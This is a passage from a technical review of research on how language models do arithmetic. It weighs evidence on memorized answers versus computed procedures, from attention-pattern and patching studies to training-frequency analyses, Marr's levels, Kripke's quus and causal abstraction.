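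The helix also fits multiplication less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on "a × 1.5" for even numbers up to 98. Patching in the real vector for *a* raised the correct answer's logit by 7.86. Patching in the helix fit raised it by 5.16, less than the 6.65 from a generic baseline of the same size, nine principal components. The helix did better than that baseline on addition. A polynomial fit raised the logit by 4.84, almost as much as the helix, so the periodic part of the representation seems to matter less for multiplication.

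This makes some sense, because a network can find the angle of a sum by adding two angles, but no equally simple rule gives the angle of a product. The test is narrow, though, because the multiplier never changes and a model could solve these problems by adding half of *a* to *a*.

### Errors on two-digit products

In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) had Qwen2.5 models answer all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 without writing out steps. Every model with at least 1.5 billion parameters solved all the one-digit products, while the smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1. Sato also counted how often each problem appeared in C4, a large collection of web text, and correlated these counts with the models' success.

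| Parameters | Accuracy | Correlation with frequency | Errors off by 10, 20, … or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0.27 | 58% |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 0.11 | 84% |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 0.04 | 90% |

Sato concludes that larger models shift from memorization to an algorithm. The correlations exaggerate this shift, because a model with few errors can't have a high correlation. If all 141 of the largest model's errors fell on the rarest problems, its correlation would still be only about 0.2, ignoring ties, while the smallest model's maximum is about 0.86. As a share of these maximums, the measured correlation falls from roughly 31% for the smallest model to 18% for the largest, a smaller decline than in the raw values. Frequency is also confounded with difficulty, since small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply.

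The errors are more informative. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 1006 for 34 × 29. The correct product is 986, so the last digit was right and the size was close. Errors like this are hard to explain with a table of whole products. They fit column multiplication with a carrying mistake, but they fit equally well a set of rules where some supply the last digit and others estimate the size.

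Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still odd or even as it should have been 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Such errors could arise if the model represents numbers with a strong period-2 component, though the researchers did not look inside the model. The share was 69.5% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model and close to chance in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. Those last two models solved only 25% and 29% of the problems, so the pattern may appear only in models that multiply well enough, or it may be specific to Qwen.

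Bolton and colleagues also tried to apply Wen and colleagues' account of addition, in which errors occur when a noisy estimate of the carry is close to a whole number. For two-digit products, the account predicted errors less well than a constant error rate would (*R*² = −1.74). They suggest that errors in the partial products and errors in their sum are too entangled for the pattern to show. Accuracy still generally fell as the number of carries rose.

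### Why ordinary training fails on long products

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. They wrote every number with its lowest digit first so that the network would produce digits in the order that carries move. After ordinary training on problems and answers, the network got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of complete answers. A 12-layer network did no better.

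The network quickly learned the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest. Those four were by then the only remaining source of error, so training adjusted the weights almost entirely to correct them, but the loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, a state that small changes to the weights don't improve.

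To find what the ordinary network was missing, the researchers changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. In a correct procedure, the low digits of the two numbers affect the middle digits of the answer through partial products and carries. The ordinary network lacked many of these dependencies.

The model also got only about 1% of the training problems right, so it had not memorized them. It had learned parts of a procedure that worked for some digits of unseen products, but it had neither a procedure nor memorized answers for the other digits.

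### A network that absorbed its written steps

The same small architecture can multiply if it is trained differently. Bai and colleagues used implicit chain of thought, a method that trains a network on examples with written steps and gradually removes those steps. For 12 × 34, the steps would contain 48, 360 and their running sum, 408. After each pass through the training set, the researchers removed another eight tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The network then solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps. Its training set covered about 0.1% of the possible pairs, so it can't have been retrieving whole products.

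Attention maps suggest that a head in the first layer typically attends to one digit from each number and writes information about the pair into the residual stream at the current position. In the second layer, heads that help predict an answer digit attend to the positions that hold the relevant pairs. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching partial products and retrieving them later.

The hundreds digit of the answer, for example, depends on the product of the two tens digits and the two products of one number's units digit with the other's hundreds digit. While the network processes the second number's hundreds digit, one first-layer head attends to the two tens digits, and another attends to the first number's units digit and the second number's hundreds digit. A second-layer head later attends to this position and collects both pairs, along with others stored at other positions.

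"Partial product" may claim slightly too much for the first step. When a head divides its attention between two digits, its output is approximately

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

where *A*<sub>i</sub> and *B*<sub>j</sub> are vectors for the two digits and α is the share of attention on the first. This sum identifies the pair 7 and 6, but something still has to turn the pair into 42. An MLP could do that with a small times table, and the analysis doesn't settle whether it does.

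The evidence for the column totals is better. A linear probe could read *t*<sub>k</sub> from the second layer much more accurately in the successful network than in the ordinary one. The successful network also represents digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10. In a three-dimensional plot of its final states, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits a parallel one. The ordinary network's states show no such pattern.

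### Changes that make ordinary training work

If the ordinary network failed because it never learned to carry information between distant digits, training it to track the column totals should help. Bai and colleagues attached a simple linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and penalized the network when the readout missed the correct total:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - t_k\right)^2$$

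The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, *z* is the readout from head *h*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With this penalty, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. It developed similar attention patterns and a head that attends to all the necessary digits at once.

The repair supports their diagnosis, but someone who already knows the procedure must supply its intermediate values. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found that changing the format can be enough. They trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of numbers with up to four digits, written highest digit first with a space between digits. Three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers exactly right, while a single run without spaces got 1%.

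They suggest that each space gives the network a position used only to prepare the next digit. Without spaces, the state at each digit has to both represent that digit and predict the next one. They have not yet tested this against other explanations, such as the extra computation that more tokens allow.

In the successful networks, the state at the space before a digit lies on a ring, and its position there varies with the carry. For the thousands digit, Satariyan and colleagues replaced this state with one from a problem that had the same sum of one-digit products but a different carry. When made after the fifth layer, the replacement changed the digit as the new carry required in 84% of cases. Because the sums matched, the state could hold either the carry alone or the whole column total, both of which are intermediate values of the procedure.

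### Matching fragments of worked solutions

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) had drawn a much broader conclusion from models' failures to multiply long numbers. It argued that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of solutions seen in training, without learning a systematic method. At the time, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

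GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplication problems was nearly perfect on unseen problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Adding written steps to the training examples did not fix this, and neither did training on answers alone for 60 epochs in an attempt to induce grokking.

"Faith and Fate" tested the matching hypothesis by representing each solution as a graph. The nodes are values, such as 42 or a carry of 4, and the links show which values each one depends on. The paper then counted how often each value, together with all the steps leading to it, had appeared in training. These fragments had appeared more often for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong.

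This correlation is consistent with both matching and calculation. Problems with small digits or zeros contain common fragments and are also easy to work out. A model that follows a procedure would reuse fragments too, since 7 × 6 = 42 is a step in calculating many products.

For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size withheld from training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed written steps with at least one error. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many of these products in its original training text. But there are 810,000 such pairs, and the model could also have worked out the answer internally while writing faulty steps. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to the model's activations.

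They also offered a mathematical argument. If a solution needs *n* independent steps and each fails with probability ε, the chance that every step is right is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, a hundred steps all succeed only 37% of the time. With an error rate of 0.01%, they all succeed 99% of the time. This compounding of errors explains why long products are difficult for any unreliable calculator, including a person working by hand, but it doesn't show that the steps come from memory.

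Later experiments weakened the claim that transformers can't learn the method. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports large gains from padding numbers with zeros and reversing the digits of the product, in tests with numbers of up to 15 digits. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, a deeper network with reversed digits scored 8.7%, and changing the mix of training examples raised this to 99.9%. Bai and colleagues and Satariyan and colleagues examined the inside of their networks and found the intermediate values of a procedure. But both teams tested only lengths that their networks had trained on, so their results don't address the finding that GPT-3 failed on longer numbers.

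### With and without written steps

Models have become much better at multiplying without written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested solve over 90% of three-digit products this way, but even frontier models cannot solve five-digit products. Sato found that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, made no mistakes multiplying numbers up to 126. It then answered 127 × 82 with 10314 instead of 10414, an error of one in the hundreds digit.

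Writing out intermediate steps extends this range. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models multiplied well only when they could produce many reasoning tokens, using 5,000 to 30,000 for a single calculation.

Multiplication in base 7 is a useful test because training text presumably contains few worked examples of it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested R1-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on six-digit products in this base. The model was right on the first attempt 14% of the time but solved 84% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, so it can evidently carry out the method, though not reliably.

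A model may also be able to write out the steps but rarely do so. In some runs in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), only a tenth or a quarter of the training examples included the steps, and the model's preferred answers were almost always wrong. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, then raised accuracy to 100% by making the model write out its steps. Testing the model before reinforcement learning would have badly underestimated what it had learned.

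### The contrast with addition

If models looked up whole problems, multiplication should not be much harder than addition, because a table of products is no larger than a table of sums over the same numbers. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, the table of products would have been far smaller, yet Llama3-8B's accuracy was 13 percentage points lower on products than on sums. Products may be rarer in training text, which would explain part of this difference even if the model used a table. But we would expect the difference if the model works answers out from parts, because a middle digit of a long product depends on many columns, while a digit of a sum usually depends on one or two.

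The contrast is therefore better evidence of how much information each answer requires than of whether a model calculates or remembers. Ordinary training on long products can fail to produce a procedure. Bai and colleagues' network failed in this way, but it had not memorized its examples, and the same architecture succeeded with a different training signal. Nobody has yet shown whether the large models that now multiply three-digit numbers without written steps keep column totals as these small networks do.

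## Evidence that some arithmetic is memorized

If a language model looks answers up, it should do best on the numbers that appear most often in its training text. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals, as long as that text is public. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did so in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using GPT-J and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection.

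### Common numbers and rare ones

The researchers counted how often each number appears in the Pile, and how often two numbers appear within five words of each other. They then asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. To measure the effect of frequency, they subtracted the model's accuracy on the least frequent tenth from its accuracy on the most frequent tenth:

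$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{top }10\%} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{bottom }10\%}$$

The table shows GPT-J's results with two worked examples in the prompt. The last three columns give the gap in percentage points for three ways of counting frequency.

| Task | Accuracy | First number | Both numbers | First number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

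GPT-J was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the rarer numbers in the test appear millions of times in the Pile, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap. The gap closed completely only when converting decades to years, which just requires appending a zero.

The figures probably overstate the effect of frequency because, as in Sato's tests of multiplication, common numbers also tend to be easier. Comparing 24 with 23 mostly avoids differences in size, but 24 has other advantages. For example, its products are all divisible by 8 and by 3, which rules out most wrong answers.

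We would expect a larger gap in the last column than in the first-number column even without lookup, because the last column ranks individual problems and the first-number column ranks averages over 50 problems. The last column may therefore not be stronger evidence for lookup, even though it counts how often a number appears near the right answer. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say they may have missed other confounding factors.

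### Stored answers or better number codes

If a model is more accurate on numbers that are common in its training data, it may have stored more answers for those numbers, or it may have learned more precise vectors for them. More precise vectors would make a general procedure more accurate by giving it better inputs. For example, a slightly inaccurate vector for 23 would reduce accuracy on every product involving 23, even if the model had never stored a product.

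Some evidence suggests that the precision of these vectors matters. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that number embeddings mostly follow a regular wave pattern, and that deviations from it explain some arithmetic errors. Moving the imprecise embeddings onto the pattern improved accuracy without giving the model new answers to look up. One of the models, OLMo 2 32B, did not follow the pattern, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

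Common numbers may have better vectors, but this is less certain. Fu and colleagues found that number codes get worse when training text separates numbers from the words around them, or when the model sees less context. A model has fewer chances to learn a rare number from context, but Fu and colleagues did not compare rare numbers with common ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) shows a strong link between frequency and representation for facts. For instance, the more often a country and its capital appear together, the more likely a model is to represent the relation between them in a simple linear form.

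To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the frequency of a number independently of the frequency of its equations.

| Training text | If the model stores answers | If it has better number codes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 and 18 are common, but 23 × 18 = 414 never appears | Usually wrong | Usually right |
| 23 and 18 are rare, but 23 × 18 = 414 appears often | Usually right | Often wrong |

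Razeghi and colleagues cite Feldman's 2020 definition of memorization as the drop in a model's accuracy on an example when that example is left out of training. The test in the first row would measure this drop for single equations, with the counts of the numbers held fixed. Researchers do this routinely with small networks. For a large language model, they would have to remove an equation from the training text in every form, including word problems and tables, and retrain the model.

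*FERMAT* (2023) sorts test problems by whether the exact expression appeared in the data used to fine-tune two models, FLAN-large and T5-base, or whether only the individual numbers did. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, which favours the number-code explanation. However, the models solved only 46% of the problems even when they had trained on the exact expression. These were word problems, so a model could have memorized the answer to an expression and still failed because it couldn't work out which expression the problem called for.

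Another approach is to teach a model arithmetic with new symbols, so that equations from its earlier training can't help directly. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B learned arithmetic with new tokens for every digit and operator. They were no better than much smaller models at handling a zero they had not seen in the arithmetic training. But the new tokens also took away the number codes the models had learned, so we can't tell from this design whether those codes or the earlier equations had helped them before.

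Researchers can also compare a model's output directly with the statistics of its training text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) explains one such measure. A simple statistical model finds the longest match for the preceding text in the training data and counts what came next, and the measure is the rank correlation between the statistical model's probabilities and the language model's. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) applied this approach to Pythia and OLMo and found a significant effect for trivia questions. The measure would be a poor test of whether sums are memorized, because if "36 + 59 =" appears in the training text, the counts favour 95, which a model that adds correctly would also favour.

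### Removing memorized text from the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorization from a model to see which other abilities it would lose. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is public, and collected passages that the model could continue word for word.

The method relies on curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights move in a particular direction. The loss on a memorized passage is very sensitive to some directions, because a small change along them makes the model lose the exact wording. These directions differ between passages, so each looks nearly flat when averaged over many texts. Directions that matter for many texts remain curved on average. Removing the flattest directions should therefore erase memorized passages while preserving whatever most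 texts share.

To estimate the average curvature, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each MLP weight matrix *W*, they recorded the incoming activations and the gradients of the loss at the output. From these they derived a set of input directions *v*<sub>j</sub> and output directions *u*<sub>i</sub>, with an estimated curvature for every pair. They then rebuilt the matrix from the set *S* of pairs with the highest curvature:

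$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,S} (u_i^{T} W v_j)\, u_i v_j^{T}$$

They did this in layers 23 to 25 of 32, keeping enough pairs to account for 60% of the total curvature. For comparison, they used an existing method that learns from a list of memorized passages which weights to switch off. The table gives scores in percent.

| Task | Original model | Curvature edit | Trained on a list |
|---|---|---|---|
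| Reciting training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source to read | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

On the tasks that Merullo and colleagues highlight, the edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy in logical reasoning, 74% to 86% in recalling facts, and 66% to 74% in mathematics. The mathematics tasks included plain two-digit addition and subtraction. On multi-step arithmetic, which came from a wider set of benchmarks, the model kept only about 40%.

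The damage seems to affect calculation specifically. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave 220, while the original gave 260.

This is probably the best evidence from outside circuit studies that arithmetic resembles memorization, since the same edit damages both. But Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the edit removed stored answers or precise mechanisms for calculating. Their method measures how widely the model uses a direction across ordinary text. Most text contains no sums, so even a completely general adding mechanism could look flat, and the edit would remove it. They could check this by measuring curvature on arithmetic alone, where directions that serve many sums should look more curved than those that serve only one.

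The results for facts are also a problem for the stored-answer explanation. The edit barely reduced accuracy on relations that are common in text, such as a country and its largest city, but it reduced accuracy on companies and their chief executives by 78%. If the model had stored common two-digit sums as firmly as common facts, we would expect the edit to have little effect on them too. However, each sum may be much rarer than those facts, and the researchers did not compare common sums with rare ones.

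The other method nearly eliminated recitation of training text but lowered multi-step arithmetic scores by only two points, which is evidence against treating arithmetic and recitation as a single ability. But it also left most of the quotations intact, so it may have left memorized sums intact too.

### Which documents influence an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents contributed to the answers of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Both models calculated the slopes of lines, and the smaller one also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. The models wrote out their steps but had to produce the result of a step like 7 − 4 without further working.

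The exact way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is impractical for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect instead:

$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{T} H^{-1} \nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *f* is the log-probability of the answer the model wrote, *L* is the loss on document *x*, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A document scores highly if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes that answer more likely.

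Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions among each question's 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model, with its steps spread over separate documents, and never for the larger one. This was not just because the answers were missing from the sample, since for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found the result of a step in documents outside the top 500.

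Ruis and colleagues found that documents that influenced a model's answer to one math question often influenced its answers to others with different numbers. A worksheet on the order of operations was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. In the smaller model, influence scores for different slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.05 for similar-looking questions that gave the slope in the prompt. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from such documents rather than retrieving answers. The evidence is weaker for linear equations, where they think superficial similarity explains most of the correlation.

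The study gives limited evidence about single calculations because the researchers measured influence on the whole written solution, much of which is text such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". A document that taught the model 7 − 4 = 3 would mainly affect one token, the 3, while a document with similar solution steps would affect many. Measuring influence on the 3 alone would better test whether the model had stored that answer.

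Documents that contained the result of a step ranked high more often than expected by chance. Of 43 such documents for the smaller model, 9 were in the top 0.02% of the ranking. The researchers searched the top more thoroughly than the rest, which inflates this share, but the model may still have memorized some steps. They also searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the training text, so they could have missed rare documents with a large influence. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

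Later work supports parts of this account but casts doubt on the method. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) reports that code examples improve mathematical reasoning, as Ruis and colleagues had suggested, but it examined fine-tuning data and did not test whether models retrieve answers. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checked estimates of influence by retraining models that had learned from web text and synthetic arithmetic. Estimates for the full training run failed the check, and rankings of data blocks from one run did not carry over to another. Ruis and colleagues had also found an average correlation of only 0.02 between their two models' scores for the same questions. Their broad comparison of facts with mathematics is therefore more trustworthy than the rank of any particular document.

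*MathaMAGICal* also tests generalization more directly. The training data contained problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. By a third of the way through training, the model solved all 200 test problems in the untrained order. Models trained without the arithmetic data solved none. The problems called for written steps, so the model could still have memorized the individual sums and products it combined.

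### Which sums a model could have stored

A model can only memorize answers that its training text contains. Web text may well contain most two-digit sums, but only a tiny fraction of the sums of long numbers. Razeghi and colleagues report that GPT-3's developers found few sums written out exactly in its training text, with a plus sign or the word "plus", and argued that memorization was unlikely to explain the model's arithmetic. But a search for exact phrases misses sums in other forms, such as tables and word problems.

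The case for stored answers is strongest for one-digit sums and products, which are few and common, and which a model can reuse inside longer calculations. Some two-digit products may plausibly be stored too, especially in older models like GPT-J, which multiplied common numbers far better than rare ones. For two-digit sums, the effect of frequency is smaller and could arise because models represent common numbers better. Models may also store answers only temporarily during training, since small networks can memorize sums before they learn a procedure. However, Pythia's rule neurons developed gradually, with no sign of an earlier mechanism. For sums of long numbers, frequency effects and the curvature edit could at most be evidence of stored fragments, because the full answers almost never appeared in the training data.

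## What makes a mechanism a computation, a table or something between

Stored fragments are hard to classify as either computation or lookup. Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9, for example, seems to hold a memorized fact, but the model uses it in many different sums. To classify such a mechanism, we need definitions of both terms. Cognitive scientists and philosophers proposed several before language models existed, usually to describe brains or people.

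### Compactness

Gallistel and King (2010), in *Memory and the Computational Brain*, distinguish lookup tables from what they call compact procedures by how much information it takes to specify each. A table lists every combination of inputs it might receive, each with its answer, so specifying it takes more information than anyone will ever get out of it. A compact procedure generates answers by combining simpler functions. It works for every input in its range, and its specification can be hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller than a table's. The extreme case of a table is a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds conversations by looking up every reply.

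For sums of two numbers with up to *n* digits, a table needs an entry for each pair, and each entry has to pick out one of 2 · 10<sup>n</sup> − 1 possible answers. Its size in bits is about

$$10^{2n}\,\log_2\left(2\cdot 10^{n}-1\right)$$

A full table of sums for two-digit numbers takes about 76,000 bits. A model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each has room for 128 billion bits, so it could easily hold that table. The table for four-digit numbers would take about 1% of that space, and the table for five-digit numbers would not fit. A table of one-digit sums needs only about 425 bits and, with a rule for carrying, is enough to add numbers of any length. Storage limits therefore rule out a full table for long sums, but not for sums like 36 + 59.

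A mechanism's compactness is better measured by the length of its description than by raw storage. A table for addition modulo 113 would need only about 87,000 bits, far less than the weights of Nanda and colleagues' Clock network take up. Yet a short description of that network, consisting of five frequencies and a few formulas, accounts for nearly everything it does. Researchers had to find that description first, so a mechanism that looks like a large table may be one that nobody has summarized yet.

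The criterion also stops being useful when there are few possible inputs. A person who adds often will use all 100 entries in the table of one-digit sums, so the table holds no more information than that person will extract from it.

Gallistel and King thought that neural networks do arithmetic by looking up arbitrary labels, not by a compact procedure, which works on symbols whose form follows from a coding rule. Their evidence about the brain is contested, and *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) accuses them of attacking a straw man. Their claim about networks is half right for language models. The token for 27 is an arbitrary label, and the model has to store a separate vector for it. But the helix formula approximately predicts that vector from the number's value, so the later layers receive something much closer to a symbol that follows a coding rule.

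### Tables inside procedures

Every procedure eventually reaches a step that the device simply performs, and a table can specify that step. The IBM 1620, a computer introduced in 1959, used a lookup table for addition in place of adder circuits, according to the electronics site All About Circuits. It added decimal numbers of varying length one digit at a time, so it could add two twelve-digit numbers without having their sum in the table.

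The inventor Percy Ludgate designed a mechanism that multiplies two digits using tables with no entries for pairs of digits. The first table gives each digit an index. The mechanism adds the two indices and looks up the product for that total in the second table. The index of 6 is 8 and the index of 7 is 33, so for 6 × 7 it looks up entry 41, which is 42.

The Clock network has a similar structure. Its embedding and output weights store values for each of 113 numbers, but the network has no separate entry for each of the 12,769 pairs.

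Finding a table inside a mechanism therefore does little to show whether the mechanism computes its answers or looks them up. How many problems each entry serves matters more, as does whether its output goes into a further step or straight into the answer. By these criteria, Haiku's entry for 6 and 9, which supplies only the last digit, belongs with the IBM 1620's digit table.

### What a device computes and how it does so

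A complete table of sums computes addition in the mathematical sense, because a function is only a mapping from inputs to outputs. The neuroscientist David Marr's account of a cash register explains why this is true and why it doesn't end the dispute. Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book on vision, describes such a device at three levels:

- **Computational theory:** what the device does and why. The register adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices.
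- **Representation and algorithm:** how it does so. It might use decimal digits, start with the units and carry.
- **Hardware:** what carries out the algorithm, such as gears, transistors or a child's brain.

A table of whole sums and column addition are the same at the top level but differ at the middle level. When researchers ask whether a language model "really adds", they usually mean the middle level, because the model's accuracy mostly answers the top-level question.

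Marr also suggests looking at errors, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Errors can therefore distinguish two devices that agree on easy problems, which is why it matters that GPT-J's wrong sums are so often off by exactly 10. Representation matters too, because it makes some information explicit and leaves the rest hard to recover. Multiplication, for example, is easy with Arabic numerals but very awkward with Roman ones. The circles in language models likewise suit addition better than multiplication.

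At Marr's top level of analysis, a cash register adds because addition follows rules that any shop would want. Buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or how they are grouped, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr says that these rules define addition, but addition modulo 113 also satisfies them, so they can't by themselves distinguish a register that adds from one that wraps around. They do exclude some stranger functions, such as Kripke's "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

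### Plus and quus

In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined a function called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both plus and quus, a function that matches plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For 68 + 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus all along.

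Any finite device raises the same problem. If a model is right on every sum up to 1,000 and often wrong beyond that, we can say that it adds but makes mistakes with large numbers. We can also say that it computes a different function without error, one that matches addition up to 1,000 and the model's own answers after that. We can't tell from the outputs which description is right, because we defined the second function to match them. So a fall in accuracy on long numbers doesn't prove that a model was never adding.

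Quus breaks Marr's rules, since adding nothing to a bill of 60 would reduce it to 5. But the rules describe what the shop needs, and someone still has to check what the register does. Similarly, training adjusted a language model's weights to fit text in which people mostly add correctly, so an answer of 5 would count as an error. That gives us a standard for judging the model's answers but doesn't show how it produces them.

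Looking inside the model seems more promising. A mechanism for quus needs a part that detects numbers of 57 or more and switches to a different answer. If the same neurons handle numbers on both sides of that limit, and their output only becomes less precise, then the simpler account is that the model adds, with errors. Kripke's objection to this kind of argument is that real machines are finite and break down, and calling something a breakdown assumes that we already know what the machine was supposed to do.

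Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a version of this problem in which one algorithm fits a network almost perfectly, but a second algorithm with the network's mistakes written into it will always fit better. They suggest that the first may still explain more, because simpler algorithms tend to predict better, or because a larger system corrects the deviations as errors. This probably wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who wants a fact about the machine rather than a useful description of it, but it is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model will solve a sum that nobody has tried.

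The networks trained on modular addition mostly avoid the difficulty because researchers can test every possible input, which leaves no untested sum where two functions could differ. These tests still don't establish which steps a network uses to reach its answers.

### Intermediate values that respond to intervention

Geiger and colleagues propose a test for the steps. A network implements an algorithm if researchers can match the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, and if interventions on matched parts have matching effects. This relation is called causal abstraction. In symbols,

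$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here 𝓛 is the network, 𝓗 is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. ω maps *i* to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation holds if running the altered network and translating its state gives the same result as running the altered algorithm.

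For example, if a network uses column addition, some part of its state should act as the carry, and researchers can test this by copying that part from one sum into another. The units produce a carry in 24 + 38 = 62 but not in 36 + 51 = 87. Copying the carry from the first sum into the second should therefore change 87 to 97. A single success could be luck, so the prediction has to hold across many pairs of sums.

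The relevant part of the state can be a set of directions rather than a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether the objects match in both pairs. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. No group of neurons matched those intermediate results, but directions found by rotating the axes of the network's state did. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for such directions, to study how Llama answers calendar questions.

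An internal state must also meet three conditions to count as representing a quantity. It must carry information about the quantity, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state's value to be wrong. A probe gives evidence about only the first condition. Patching gives evidence about the other two, because it puts a false value into the network and shows whether the answer changes to match. For example, swapping lookup features changed the date Haiku gave for a journal volume.

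How strict the test is depends on the algorithm it checks for. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a set of input-output pairs is already a causal model with two nodes, and that it abstracts any network that produces those outputs. Passing the test for addition as a single step therefore shows only that the network gives the right answers. The test can distinguish a procedure from a table only if the algorithm contains intermediate variables, such as a carry.

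### When almost any network matches any algorithm

Even a table of whole answers can appear to contain a carry. Suppose a network looks up 95 for 36 + 59 and its state still holds both operands. A researcher could define "the carry" as the answer's tens digit minus the operands' tens digits, which is 9 − 3 − 5 = 1. If they then set this carry to 0 by changing the 9 in the state to an 8, the network would answer 85. Every prediction about the carry would come true, although the network never used one to reach its answer.

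*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any reversible map of a network's states, however complicated, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under certain conditions. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The map itself can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It sorts the states by whatever variable the algorithm requires and, after an intervention, selects a state that leads to the required output.

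Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names recur. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible map with several layers of its own to match this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random weights. In the model with 410 million parameters, the match was near perfect at every stage of training, even though the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete.

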